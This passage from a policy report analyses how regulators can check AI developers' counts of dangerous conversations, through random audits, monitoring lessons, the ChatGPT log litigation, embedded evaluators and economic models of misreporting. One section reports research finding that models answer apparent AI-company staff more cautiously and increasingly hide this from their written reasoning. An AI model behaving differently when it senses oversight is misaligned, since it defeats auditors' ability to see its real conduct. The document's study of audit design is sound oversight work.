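In a spot audit, an auditor who can open the developer's records checks a small sample of records or answers, chosen so that the developer can't predict it. Only the users in the sample lose any privacy, and a developer that has falsified records can't tell which ones it will have to show.

### The chance of finding a false record

Suppose the developer in the worked question got its answer of 10 by listing 30 of the 40 helpful conversations as refusals. Its list of refusals then has 1,990 entries, of which 30 are false. The auditor picks some entries at random and reads them.

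If the auditor reads *n* of the *N* entries, any one false entry has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample. The chance that all *m* false entries stay out is about

(1 − *n*/*N*)ᵐ

The formula slightly overstates the risk of missing every false entry. If the auditor doesn't pick one false entry, all the picks come from the remaining entries, so each other false entry is slightly more likely to be picked.

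For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, the formula has to equal 0.05. With 30 false entries, *n*/*N* comes to 0.095, so the auditor has to read about 190 of the 1,990 entries. At five minutes per entry, one person could do that in two days.

| False records | Records to read from a list of 1,990 | Records to read from a list of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 190 | 9.5 million |
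| 10 | 515 | 26 million |
| 3 | 1,257 | 63 million |
| 1 | 1,891 | 95 million |

Spot audits are therefore better at exposing large falsehoods than small ones. If only one entry is false, the auditor has to read 95 per cent of the list to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, so sampling saves almost no reading for a regulator that wants to know whether something happened even once. A clean sample of 190 is good evidence that the developer hid fewer than 30 conversations, but it doesn't confirm the answer of 10, because a developer that hid five would pass about 61 per cent of the time.

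A single false entry proves that the answer was wrong, but not how many entries are false. On average, a sample of 190 would contain about three of the 30 false entries. An auditor who found three would estimate that the whole list contained 31, but the real number could plausibly be from 7 to 90. The next step would be to read the other 1,800 entries, which would take one person nearly four weeks. A regulator could read the whole list from the start, so the main reason to sample first is to avoid reading 1,800 private conversations when nothing is wrong.

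Auditors also make mistakes. An auditor who recognises substantive help only four times out of five would need to read about 240 entries instead of 190.

A regulator can make up for small samples by repeating them. Suppose a developer hides 30 conversations every quarter and an auditor reads 50 entries each time. The auditor has a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden conversation in a single quarter, and about a 95 per cent chance within a year.

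The same reasoning applies to whole answers. If a developer answers 40 questions in a year and three answers are false, an auditor who checks ten of the 40 at random has an almost 60 per cent chance of finding at least one false answer.

### Choosing the list

The developer could instead have hidden the 30 conversations among the other 100 million by removing the monitoring software's flags from them. The auditor would still have to read 9.5 per cent of the list, but that would now mean 9.5 million conversations, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

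The share of a list that the auditor has to read depends only on the number of false records and the chance of detection the regulator wants, so a longer list means more reading. A regulator should therefore sample from the shortest list that is certain to contain any false records that exist. However, the developer's own software usually makes the short lists, and it may have missed conversations it should have flagged.

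The regulator could make its own list. For example, it could have an agreed program search the whole committed log for any conversation that mentions a dangerous pathogen or certain laboratory equipment. If the search returned 50,000 conversations, including the 30 hidden ones, the auditor would have to read about 4,750 of them, which would take one person ten weeks. The program could run in a secure enclave so the auditor would see only the sampled conversations.

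The regulator could also plant records. Its staff would pose as ordinary users, ask for help with a biological weapon, and keep a copy of every exchange in which the model helped. If the developer hides three-quarters of the helpful conversations, as it does in the worked question, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding none of five planted ones. But the model helps in only 2 per cent of flagged conversations, so the staff would need about 250 attempts to get five. The developer might notice a burst of similar requests from new accounts. The regulator would also have to keep the model's replies secret.

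Planted conversations can also expose a falsehood that sampling would never find. If the developer's software rewrote the 30 replies as refusals before committing to the log, every record in the sample would look like a genuine refusal. But the regulator keeps its own copy of the model's replies to the conversations it planted, and can compare that copy with the log.

### Drawing the sample

The developer should commit to its labelled list and give its answer before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, it could correct only the 190 sampled entries and leave the rest false.

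The regulator and developer should choose the sample using random numbers that both contribute or that come from a public source, as they would when adding noise to an answer. The developer shouldn't pick the sample, and if the regulator picked it alone, the developer might accuse it of hunting for embarrassing conversations. Once the sample is chosen, the developer would open those records, and the auditor would check them against the published root.

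The two sides also need a strict rule for records the developer can't produce. Since a sample of 190 contains only about three false entries on average, a developer could usually pass by claiming that three of the chosen records were corrupted and offering three others. The auditor should treat a missing record as false unless the developer can prove it had a good reason to delete the record before the draw, such as a user's dated request.

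### Air pollution on days without monitoring

Predictable checks have distorted the measurement of air pollution in the United States. Under the federal Clean Air Act, many monitors take readings on a fixed six-day cycle. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to examine air quality on the five days between readings.

Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021) reports that Zou compiled daily satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 for the areas near about 1,200 monitoring sites, 30 to 50 per cent of which reported only once every six days. Near those six-day sites, the air was 1.6 per cent cleaner on monitoring days. After a station closed, pollution on the former monitoring days rose to match the other days. The schedule almost certainly caused the difference, since weather would not follow a six-day cycle that ended when a station closed.

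Zou found that polluters briefly cut emissions on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and the city was at greater risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. According to the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were closely associated with wood-product manufacturing and mining.

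An average gap of 1.6 per cent is small, but an AI developer could probably produce a much larger one, because it can switch on a stricter filter in seconds, while a factory has to cut production or change how it runs. If the regulator always took its sample from the last week of the quarter, the developer could run the stricter filter only that week, and the sample would be misleading even though every record in it was genuine. The regulator should therefore make the sampling dates as unpredictable as the choice of records. Zou could expose the problem because satellites measured the air every day, but a regulator has no such independent record of a developer's conversations.

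Some local governments seem to have gone further and switched monitors off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether more than 1,300 monitors shut down when counties issued air-quality alerts, which the counties based on their own pollution forecasts. They found clusters of monitors that showed this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Innocent breakdowns should not be more common on days when the local government expected bad air. An AI regulator could run the same test on a conversation log, checking whether gaps are more common around the release of a new model or a known failure of its safeguards.

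### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other news organisations later brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reproduced their articles in its replies to users. The two sides disputed whether OpenAI should search its own logs and hand over the results, or give the news organisations a large sample to search themselves.

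OpenAI's objection of 24 November 2025 describes how the two sides arrived at the sample (OpenAI, 2025). In May 2024 the news organisations asked for conversations related to their content. OpenAI replied that they would have to use a sample because its logs were compressed and could not be readily searched. In May 2025 the news organisations proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the news organisations asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted 20 million. In August they chose the individual conversations from a list of metadata (facts such as dates) that OpenAI had supplied.

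The sample's size mattered because relevant conversations were rare. The news organisations' expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations contained relevant material, which would mean 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. With 200 relevant conversations, an estimate of how often they occur has a margin of error of about 14 per cent. At the same rate, a sample of 120 million would contain 1,200 and reduce the margin to about 6 per cent, but most of the benefit came from the first 20 million.

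In October 2025 the news organisations asked for the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to search it and hand over only the matches. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in her *Order* of 7 November, told OpenAI to produce all of it. She found that OpenAI had not explained why the court's confidentiality order and OpenAI's own "exhaustive de-identification" were inadequate. She also cited a similar case, brought by music publishers against Anthropic, in which the court had ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records.

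OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, objecting that Anthropic had volunteered that sample. On 12 November the news organisations replied that the removal of identifying details and the confidentiality order already protected users. News Plaintiffs (2025) also denied having conceded that 99.99 per cent of the conversations were irrelevant, citing OpenAI research suggesting that 14 to 24 per cent of users looked for the kinds of information that news organisations publish. OpenAI (2025) answered this well in a letter to the court on 14 November, since a question about how to poach an egg is not evidence that ChatGPT copied a newspaper.

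According to the same letter, OpenAI's proposed search would use n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in the articles. The letter also contained a warning that OpenAI's procedure for removing names would leave in private details that do not directly identify anybody, such as medical or financial information. In its objection ten days later, OpenAI noted that in 2006 two New York Times reporters identified one of the 650,000 anonymised users whose searches AOL had published.

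District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). His ruling left in place Wang's rejection of OpenAI's offer to run the search itself, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

OpenAI's offer was essentially question-only oversight, and the court turned it down. The judges decided that the news organisations could have the records without too great a loss of privacy, so there was little need to rely on OpenAI's search. They did not find that OpenAI would have searched dishonestly. A regulator that can't take the records doesn't have the court's option of bypassing the developer's search.

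In principle, OpenAI could have run the search, and the news organisations could have checked a random sample of the conversations that did not match. If the search missed half of the relevant conversations, between 100 and 600 would remain among the nearly 20 million that did not match. By the formula, the news organisations would have to check between about 100,000 and 590,000 of these for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one that was relevant. Their demand for the full set of conversations was therefore more reasonable than the small share of relevant conversations suggests.

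### Problems with OpenAI's sample

In July 2026, after the court order, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI let more than a million of the chosen conversations be deleted before it produced the sample, and replaced them with others. They say it replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error". Together, the replacements make up almost 9 per cent of the sample. They claim that the sample was left with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up live web pages. Those conversations were especially important to their case.

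They also say that the version OpenAI produced in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions, and quote Wang calling the data "unusable". In January, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

The news organisations' most serious allegation is that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its logs for their articles, although it already held 78 million searchable conversations with identifying details removed. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these as "recently discovered". Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that they dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text.

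OpenAI disputes the allegations. In August it accused the news organisations of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the process. Some of the deletions have an innocent explanation, because users had deleted the conversations or chosen not to have them saved.

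The case is a warning to regulators even if OpenAI acted in good faith throughout. The news organisations chose the conversations, but they chose from OpenAI's list and depended on OpenAI to keep the records until it delivered them. A commitment would have exposed the substitutions immediately but would not have recovered the missing conversations. A regulator should also be careful when a developer says that a question is too difficult to answer, because that claim also comes from an interested party. The regulator can ask whether the company has ever run a similar search for its own purposes.

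### Tests of which model is running

A spot audit can also check whether the public service runs the declared model. The regulator sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, perhaps one in a secure enclave. Because a model's replies are partly random, the regulator then tests whether the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the developer submits a cautious model that helps with 0.5 per cent of dangerous requests but gives the public a model that helps with 2 per cent. If the regulator only counts how often each model helps, it needs to send each about 860 dangerous requests for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This assumes the usual false-alarm rate of 5 per cent when the models are identical.

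Comparing the exact words of harmless replies usually takes far fewer requests than testing harmful behavior directly, because two models phrase many things differently. But the comparison can be too sensitive. FlashProve's whole-number version of a model differs from the original in 6.8 per cent of its word choices on one set of texts. A regulator that compared 43 word choices would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one difference, even though the change in arithmetic may not affect safety. The regulator should decide in advance how large a difference matters, and test the harmful behavior directly if it finds one that large.

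False alarms also accumulate over repeated tests. A regulator that ran a weekly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would accuse an honest developer two or three times a year. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, this would happen about once every 19 years, but the regulator would need more requests to detect a real difference.

A developer could also use a different model for only some of its traffic. If it sent one request in ten to another model, the regulator would need 29 requests for a 95 per cent chance of reaching that model at least once. Testing today also provides no evidence about the model that was running two months ago. For the worked question, the regulator would have to collect replies throughout the quarter, which could also reveal whether the developer had changed its model halfway through.

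A more basic problem is that the model may behave differently when the regulator is watching. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, reported in August 2026 that leading models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. As Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behavior harder to notice.

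Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that a random sample of ordinary conversations would not help people anticipate new problems. Chiodo's approach suits the worked question better because the regulator wants to know what the model has already done for real users. Steinhardt's objection matters more when a regulator must decide whether a model is safe to release.

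### Evaluators inside the company

Sampling is a poor way to find conversations that the monitoring software never flagged. Someone inside the company could learn what the software doesn't flag much faster by reading its code or asking the people who maintain it. Since September 2026, AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators this kind of standing access.

In a 12 September essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings, according to Krywko. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said he would welcome evaluators with employee-level access.

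The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, replied on 18 September with a list of conditions. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the forum wants evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own assessors. It also wants them to be able to speak to the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation. The letter's signatories, who included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked each company to bring in several evaluators with different specialities.

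Anthropic announced its arrangement in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

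Anthropic's terms for METR look closer to the Forum's conditions on access, while OpenAI has done more to bring in different specialities. In the worked question, an agreed scope could seriously limit an evaluator. If the scope covered tests of new models but not records of their use, the evaluator could work at the company for a year without any right to open the log.

Critics doubt that evaluators can remain independent under such arrangements. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff will struggle to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also insists that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. To help auditors stay impartial despite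 this contact, companies could rotate them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between audit work and the industry, and payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Redactions are the other main concern. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This seems too harsh, since some findings would help a thief or a terrorist. Edwards is more convincing when she warns that decisions about redactions will be political and commercial. A developer could easily call a count of 40 dangerous conversations proprietary, for example. One remedy is to give the regulator the full report and publish a redacted one, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests for some cases.

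### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much a reader can rely on each audit.

At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system over a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. The paper describes this as the best that current practice achieves and recommends it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess its risks as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 rely on progressively fewer assumptions, and an auditor at AAL-4 could rule out any significant deception by the company. According to the paper, neither level was technically or organisationally feasible as of January 2026.

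A check of 190 entries from a list made by the developer would probably fit AAL-1, even if the mathematics is sound, because the auditor takes the list on trust. It would come closer to AAL-2 if the auditor could also examine how the monitoring software makes the list and question the staff who label conversations. Evaluators inside the company could do this work, but only if they have access to the relevant systems. Their presence would not bring an audit to AAL-4, because a determined company could still withhold some records from them.

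*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and withdraw them when those conditions change. An auditor who confirmed the count for one quarter should not let the developer cite that finding once a new model or filter is in use. Evaluators with standing access would be well placed to notice such a change.

### When standing access ends question-only oversight

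A regulator is no longer limited to asking questions if it can choose what evaluators with standing access examine and hear their findings without the developer's approval. In the worked question, the regulator would draw 190 random numbers, and the evaluators would open the matching records on the developer's premises and report directly to the regulator. The data would never leave the building, but the regulator would no longer depend on the developer's answer. The same would be true if the regulator placed its own officials inside the company.

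The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI differ because the companies made them voluntarily with private organisations. Their announced terms don't require the evaluators to answer a regulator's questions. The regulator would still get its count from the developer and could compare it only with the unredacted findings on whatever the evaluators chose to investigate. For now, these evaluators supplement question-only oversight, but a regulator can't rely on them to notice that 40 had become 10 unless checking that number is part of their job.

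The two approaches work best together. Evaluators inside the company can check that the monitoring software flags the right conversations and that every machine writes to the log. After those checks, the regulator can rely on a small random sample from the list of 1,990. The sample also helps the regulator check the evaluators, because false entries in a list they approved would mean that they missed something or that the developer misled them.

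## Incentives to misreport

A good chance of detection won't stop a developer from lying if it gains more from the lie than it would lose from the punishment. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly among taxpayers, polluters and ordinary criminals. Their work helps to predict when an AI developer would report a figure of 10 when the true one is 40.

### When a false answer pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. In this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. For a developer that cares only about money, a false answer pays if

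*G* > *p* × *F*

Here *G* is the developer's gain from the false answer, *p* is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes it, and *F* is the penalty.

Suppose that the developer in the worked question saves $100 million by answering 10, because an answer of 40 would force it to withdraw the model and rebuild its safeguards. If its turnover is $50 billion, the maximum EU fine of 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, and lying loses money on average once *p* exceeds 100/1,500, or about 6.7 per cent. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is only 1 per cent of the gain, so it could not deter this lie by itself even if the state caught every lie.

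The required chance of detection depends on what the developer really expects to pay.

| Expected cost if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| $1.5 billion, paid at once | 6.7% |
| $1.5 billion, paid five years later (discounted at 10% a year) | 10.7% |
| $150 million, a tenth of the maximum | 67% |
| $1 million | No chance is high enough |

Ofcom fined TikTok and the company behind OnlyFans less than £2 million each for giving it wrong answers, so a developer that did the same might reasonably expect a fine much lower than the legal maximum.

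Spot audits can reach the lower thresholds. If the regulator picked one answer in 14 at random and audited it with a sample of 190 records, it would catch this lie about 6.8 per cent of the time. But the developer can choose how to lie after it learns how the regulator checks. If the developer rewrites the 30 replies before committing to the log, the same audit will find nothing, so the regulator should base *p* on the lie hardest to detect.

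If offenders respond only to the expected fine, *p* × *F*, a regulator can halve its audits, double the fine and deter just as many lies. That is useful when auditors are scarce, but the law caps the fine, and Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. People who like risk also respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the penalty, while the reverse is true of people who dislike risk. Becker cites studies of seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. It is unclear whether AI developers would respond the same way, though a company racing its competitors may accept gambles that a bank would refuse.

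### Reputation and personal liability

Customers can punish a lie more heavily than a court does. If they cancelled $500 million of contracts after the developer's lie came out, a 20 per cent chance of detection would deter it, even with a fine of only $1 million. However, some of those customers would also have left if the developer had truthfully reported 40 dangerous conversations, so only the extra loss from lying is a deterrent. A company that advertises its models as safe has a lot to lose from either an exposed lie or an honest answer of 40.

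Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, while the employee who wrote 10 may have been protecting a bonus or a launch date. Personal liability gives that employee more to lose. In the example, a 5 per cent risk of the maximum EU fine wouldn't deter the company, but many people would refuse to run a 5 per cent risk of prison for their employer. The threat mainly affects people who know that the number is false, so it can also give senior managers a reason not to ask whether it's true.

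Becker's condition treats the company as one person who weighs the gain from lying against the expected fine. In reality, an engineer writes the counting program, reviewers label conversations, lawyers draft the reply and an executive approves it. The company might lie even when the expected fine exceeds the gain, because the executive expects to leave before any fine arrives, or tell the truth despite the gain from lying, because the engineer refuses to cooperate. A careless miscount involves no decision to lie, but a fine for negligence still gives the company a reason to pay someone to check the count.

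### Four models of reporting

Becker's condition predicts when a developer will lie, but a regulator also has to decide how much to believe an answer and whether to check it. Four economic models address these problems, starting from different assumptions.

| Model | What the developer can do | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Say anything at no cost | Never check |
| Disclosure | Prove the truth or stay silent, but not lie | Draw conclusions from silence |
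| Costly verification | Lie, unless someone checks | Pay to learn the truth |
| Self-reporting | Admit a violation or stay silent | Charge less for an admission |

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. Most answers from AI developers fall between them, because a developer can lie but takes some risk when it does.

### Cheap talk

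In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The receiver can't check the message, both sides know how their interests differ, and the sender faces no direct penalty for any message, true or false. Crawford and Sobel prove that the sender then reveals, at best, a range that contains the truth.

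Suppose the number of dangerous conversations could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The regulator orders one day of extra safety testing for each dangerous conversation it expects. The developer always wants ten fewer days of testing than the regulator would order if it knew the true number, and its dissatisfaction grows with the square of the difference between the days ordered and the days it wants.

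The most informative answer the developer can credibly give is then "under 70" or "over 70". The regulator orders 35 days of testing after the first answer and 85 after the second, the middle of each range. A developer with exactly 70 conversations wants 60 days, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so it doesn't care which answer it gives. With fewer than 70 it prefers the first answer, and with more it prefers the second. If the developer reported an exact number, the regulator would expect it to be an understatement and couldn't treat an answer of 10 differently from an answer of 40.

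If the developer wanted only five days less, it could credibly distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about 53 and 87. If it wanted at least 25 days less, the regulator would learn nothing from its answers. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), the sender can reveal everything when the two sides have common interests, and neither side gains from talking when their interests are directly opposed.

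This model fits the White House accord fairly well, since the accord carries no penalty for a false answer. It also fits vague descriptions of company practice, which are hard to disprove. The model suggests that a regulator should rely more on answers about subjects where its interests and the developer's mostly agree. For example, both want to prevent theft of an AI model's weights, so a developer has good reason to describe a new threat accurately, but less reason to admit that the weights have already been stolen.

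The basic model fits less well when a developer reports a count that the regulator might audit, because the developer risks a fine for lying. The model also has only one message, whereas developers answer the same regulator year after year. If officials catch a developer lying once, they may doubt its later answers, including the true ones.

### Disclosure and silence

Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, began the study of senders who can withhold information but can't lie about it. A zero-knowledge proof puts a developer in roughly this position for a log it has committed to, since the developer can prove the count or refuse to, but can't prove a false one.

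The regulator can then treat silence as a sign of a very high count, without forcing anyone to answer. Suppose again that every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the regulator assumed that silent developers had the average count of 50, any developer with fewer than 50 dangerous conversations would prove its number. The remaining silent developers would average 75, so those with fewer than 75 would prove theirs too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible count gains nothing by proving it.

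This argument holds only if proof costs nothing, the developer has no other reason for silence, and the regulator knows the developer has the answer. AI developers can often dispute the first two conditions. A proof might require new software, and a developer could object that answering a question would expose its users or trade secrets. The regulator can weaken these excuses by paying for the proof and asking only for a total.

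The third premise is the weakest. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer has never counted, and the regulator can't tell whether it has. A developer that knows its count will then stay silent if the count is above about 59, because the regulator may think it doesn't know. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the cutoff rises to about 76. A regulator therefore learns more from silence when it knows what records and counts a developer keeps.

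### Choosing not to know

A developer can also make sure it doesn't know the answer. It can leave flagged conversations unlabelled, set the monitoring software to flag very little, or delete logs after a few days. If the regulator then asks for a count, the developer can truthfully say it doesn't have one.

*Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) adds such a choice to Crawford and Sobel's model by letting the sender decide what to learn before giving advice. Its examples include investment bankers and doctors, for whom learning takes substantial effort. In the worked question, learning takes little effort, since one person could read all 2,000 conversations in about four weeks. The greater burden for the developer is having to act on what it finds.

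Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the count would force it to spend $100 million on repairs. If it plans to answer honestly, counting has an expected cost of $30 million, so it is better off not counting unless the penalty for failing to count is larger than that. Such a penalty is easier to enforce than one for lying, because the regulator always notices when no number arrives. If the regulator noticed only one in 15 missing answers, the penalty would have to exceed $450 million.

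The regulator could require developers to label flagged conversations every quarter, before it asks about them. It could also use a power like Ofcom's to require developers to produce information that doesn't yet exist, or count with its own program. It would need a minimum standard for the monitoring software, since a developer could otherwise meet the labeling requirement by flagging almost nothing. If a developer still has no count, the regulator could assume an unfavorable one and order the repairs anyway. That would be harsh on a small company without the staff to review its logs, so the duty should probably depend on company size.

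Penalizing developers for the problems they find can discourage them from looking. Suppose one developer carefully reviews its log and reports 40 problems, while a rival never looks. If the first developer fares worse, both will have less reason to look. The regulator could reduce this effect by treating failure to look as a separate violation and by giving the first developer time to fix its safeguards.

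Whether a developer can be penalized for a truthful but incomplete answer depends on the wording of the law. A developer that has read only a quarter of the flagged conversations could truthfully say that it "knows of" ten cases. The EU could fine it for giving an incomplete answer. Under California's good-faith exception, a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable not to read the rest.

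### Which answers to audit

A regulator with few auditors should concentrate on answers that would benefit the developer if false. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, derives this rule from a two-party contract that can be read as a loan from an investor to a company. Only the company knows its profit, but the investor can learn the exact figure through a costly audit. Before the profit is known, they agree which reports will lead to an audit and what the company will pay in each case.

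Townsend shows that the best such contract audits only low profits. When profits are above some level, the company pays a fixed amount without an audit. The amount has to be fixed because otherwise the company would always report whichever unaudited profit led to the lowest payment. When profits are low, the company asks for an audit and pays less. This resembles ordinary debt, in which a borrower either pays what it owes or goes through bankruptcy.

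In the worked question, a low count of dangerous conversations benefits the developer. Suppose the regulator orders the same $100 million repair program for any count of 20 or more. It needn't audit an answer of 40, because a developer gains nothing by falsely reporting that number. It should audit answers below 20. If it wanted to order more repairs for 80 conversations than for 25, it would also have to audit answers of 25, because a developer with 80 would be tempted to report 25.

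Two of Townsend's assumptions fit AI developers poorly. Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, but an auditor who reads a doctored log will confirm the false count. Townsend also assumes that audits cost enough to be worth limiting, but a few weeks of reading costs very little compared with a $100 million decision. A regulator could afford to audit every low answer to an important question, and users' privacy is a better reason than money to limit audits.

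Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than a fixed rule. Mookherjee and Png, in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, model taxation and find that in very general circumstances the best policy is to audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers whose reports turn out to be true. An AI regulator could reward a truthful developer by refunding part of its supervision fee. Promising fewer audits the next year would be a worse reward, because it would lower the chance of catching a later lie.

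A regulator may find it hard to keep such a promise to audit. If the threat works, every developer tells the truth, and every audit looks like a waste of money. Pollrich (2017) notes in *Mediated audits* that a costly audit may no longer be in the auditor's interest once the reports are in. Outsiders also struggle to check whether a regulator is choosing audits at random, since one that audited nobody could say that no company had been selected.

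*Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) offers one solution for income tax, in which the government gives a manager authority over audits and bases the manager's rewards only on publicly observable totals. An AI regulator could give a separate office a fixed audit budget and judge it on the number of audits it completes. The regulator could also use a public source of random numbers to choose which answers to audit, so that everyone would know if the office skipped one.

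### Lower penalties for self-reporting

Audits are less necessary if developers admit their violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider people who have caused harm. They can report it and pay a certain penalty *r*, or stay silent and face a probability *p* of paying a larger penalty *s*. If they care only about the expected cost, they report when

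*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

A developer facing a 10 per cent chance of detection and a $1.5 billion penalty would pay up to $150 million to settle. If the regulator sets *r*, the penalty for those who report themselves, at exactly that amount, the harmful act is no more tempting than before. The regulator also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate the people who report. People who dislike risk benefit too, since they exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

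Kaplow and Shavell's model needs an adjustment for false answers because its offenders keep whatever they gained from the harmful act, while a developer that corrects its answer from 10 to 40 has to start the $100 million repair program it had avoided. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is $150 million, so the developer would correct the answer only if the reduced penalty were at most $50 million. At a 5 per cent chance, the expected fine is $75 million, and the developer would not correct the answer even in return for a full pardon.

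A pardon could also encourage lying if it let a developer profit from an unsafe model for a quarter and then confess without penalty. The reduced penalty should therefore at least equal what the developer earned from the delay. The offer should also end when the regulator selects an answer for audit, or developers would wait to see whether they had been chosen before confessing.

Companies sometimes report their own errors, as TikTok did with Ofcom. But a developer can only report an error it has noticed, and a low penalty for self-reported errors won't help much if nobody at the company rechecks its counts. Kaplow and Shavell themselves warn that self-reporting loses its advantages under some methods of enforcement.

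### Danish taxes and other people's records

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) compared what people report when only they know the truth with what they report when someone else has told the authorities. The experiment used a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

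Auditors found that people had hidden almost none of the income that employers, banks and other third parties had already reported, but roughly 40 per cent of the income that no third party had reported. The second figure is probably too low, since auditors miss some evasion. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

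The same people were honest about one kind of income and often dishonest about another, so the difference can't come mainly from their character. A false statement about wages contradicts a third-party report that the tax authority already has, which raises the probability of detection, *p* in Becker's condition, to nearly 1 even without an audit.

The result gives AI regulators a strong reason to seek records from someone other than the developer, but it is hard to find a third party that has the right records and no reason to help the developer. In tax, employers are good sources on wages because they usually deduct them from their own taxable profits, so they have little reason to understate them.

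Cloud providers have a similar reason to keep full records of computing use, because they charge for it. Business customers, who pay developers for each request, have a reason to dispute an inflated bill. Their records could therefore help confirm that the developer handled 100 million conversations. But a bill doesn't show whether the model helped someone build a weapon, so these records are much less useful for checking the answer of 10. Some cloud companies have also invested in the developers they serve and would lose money in a scandal.

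Customers who keep complete conversations could provide stronger evidence. A company that runs a chatbot on the developer's model might discover a dangerous reply and report it, especially if it feared being blamed. But it might instead say nothing and switch suppliers.

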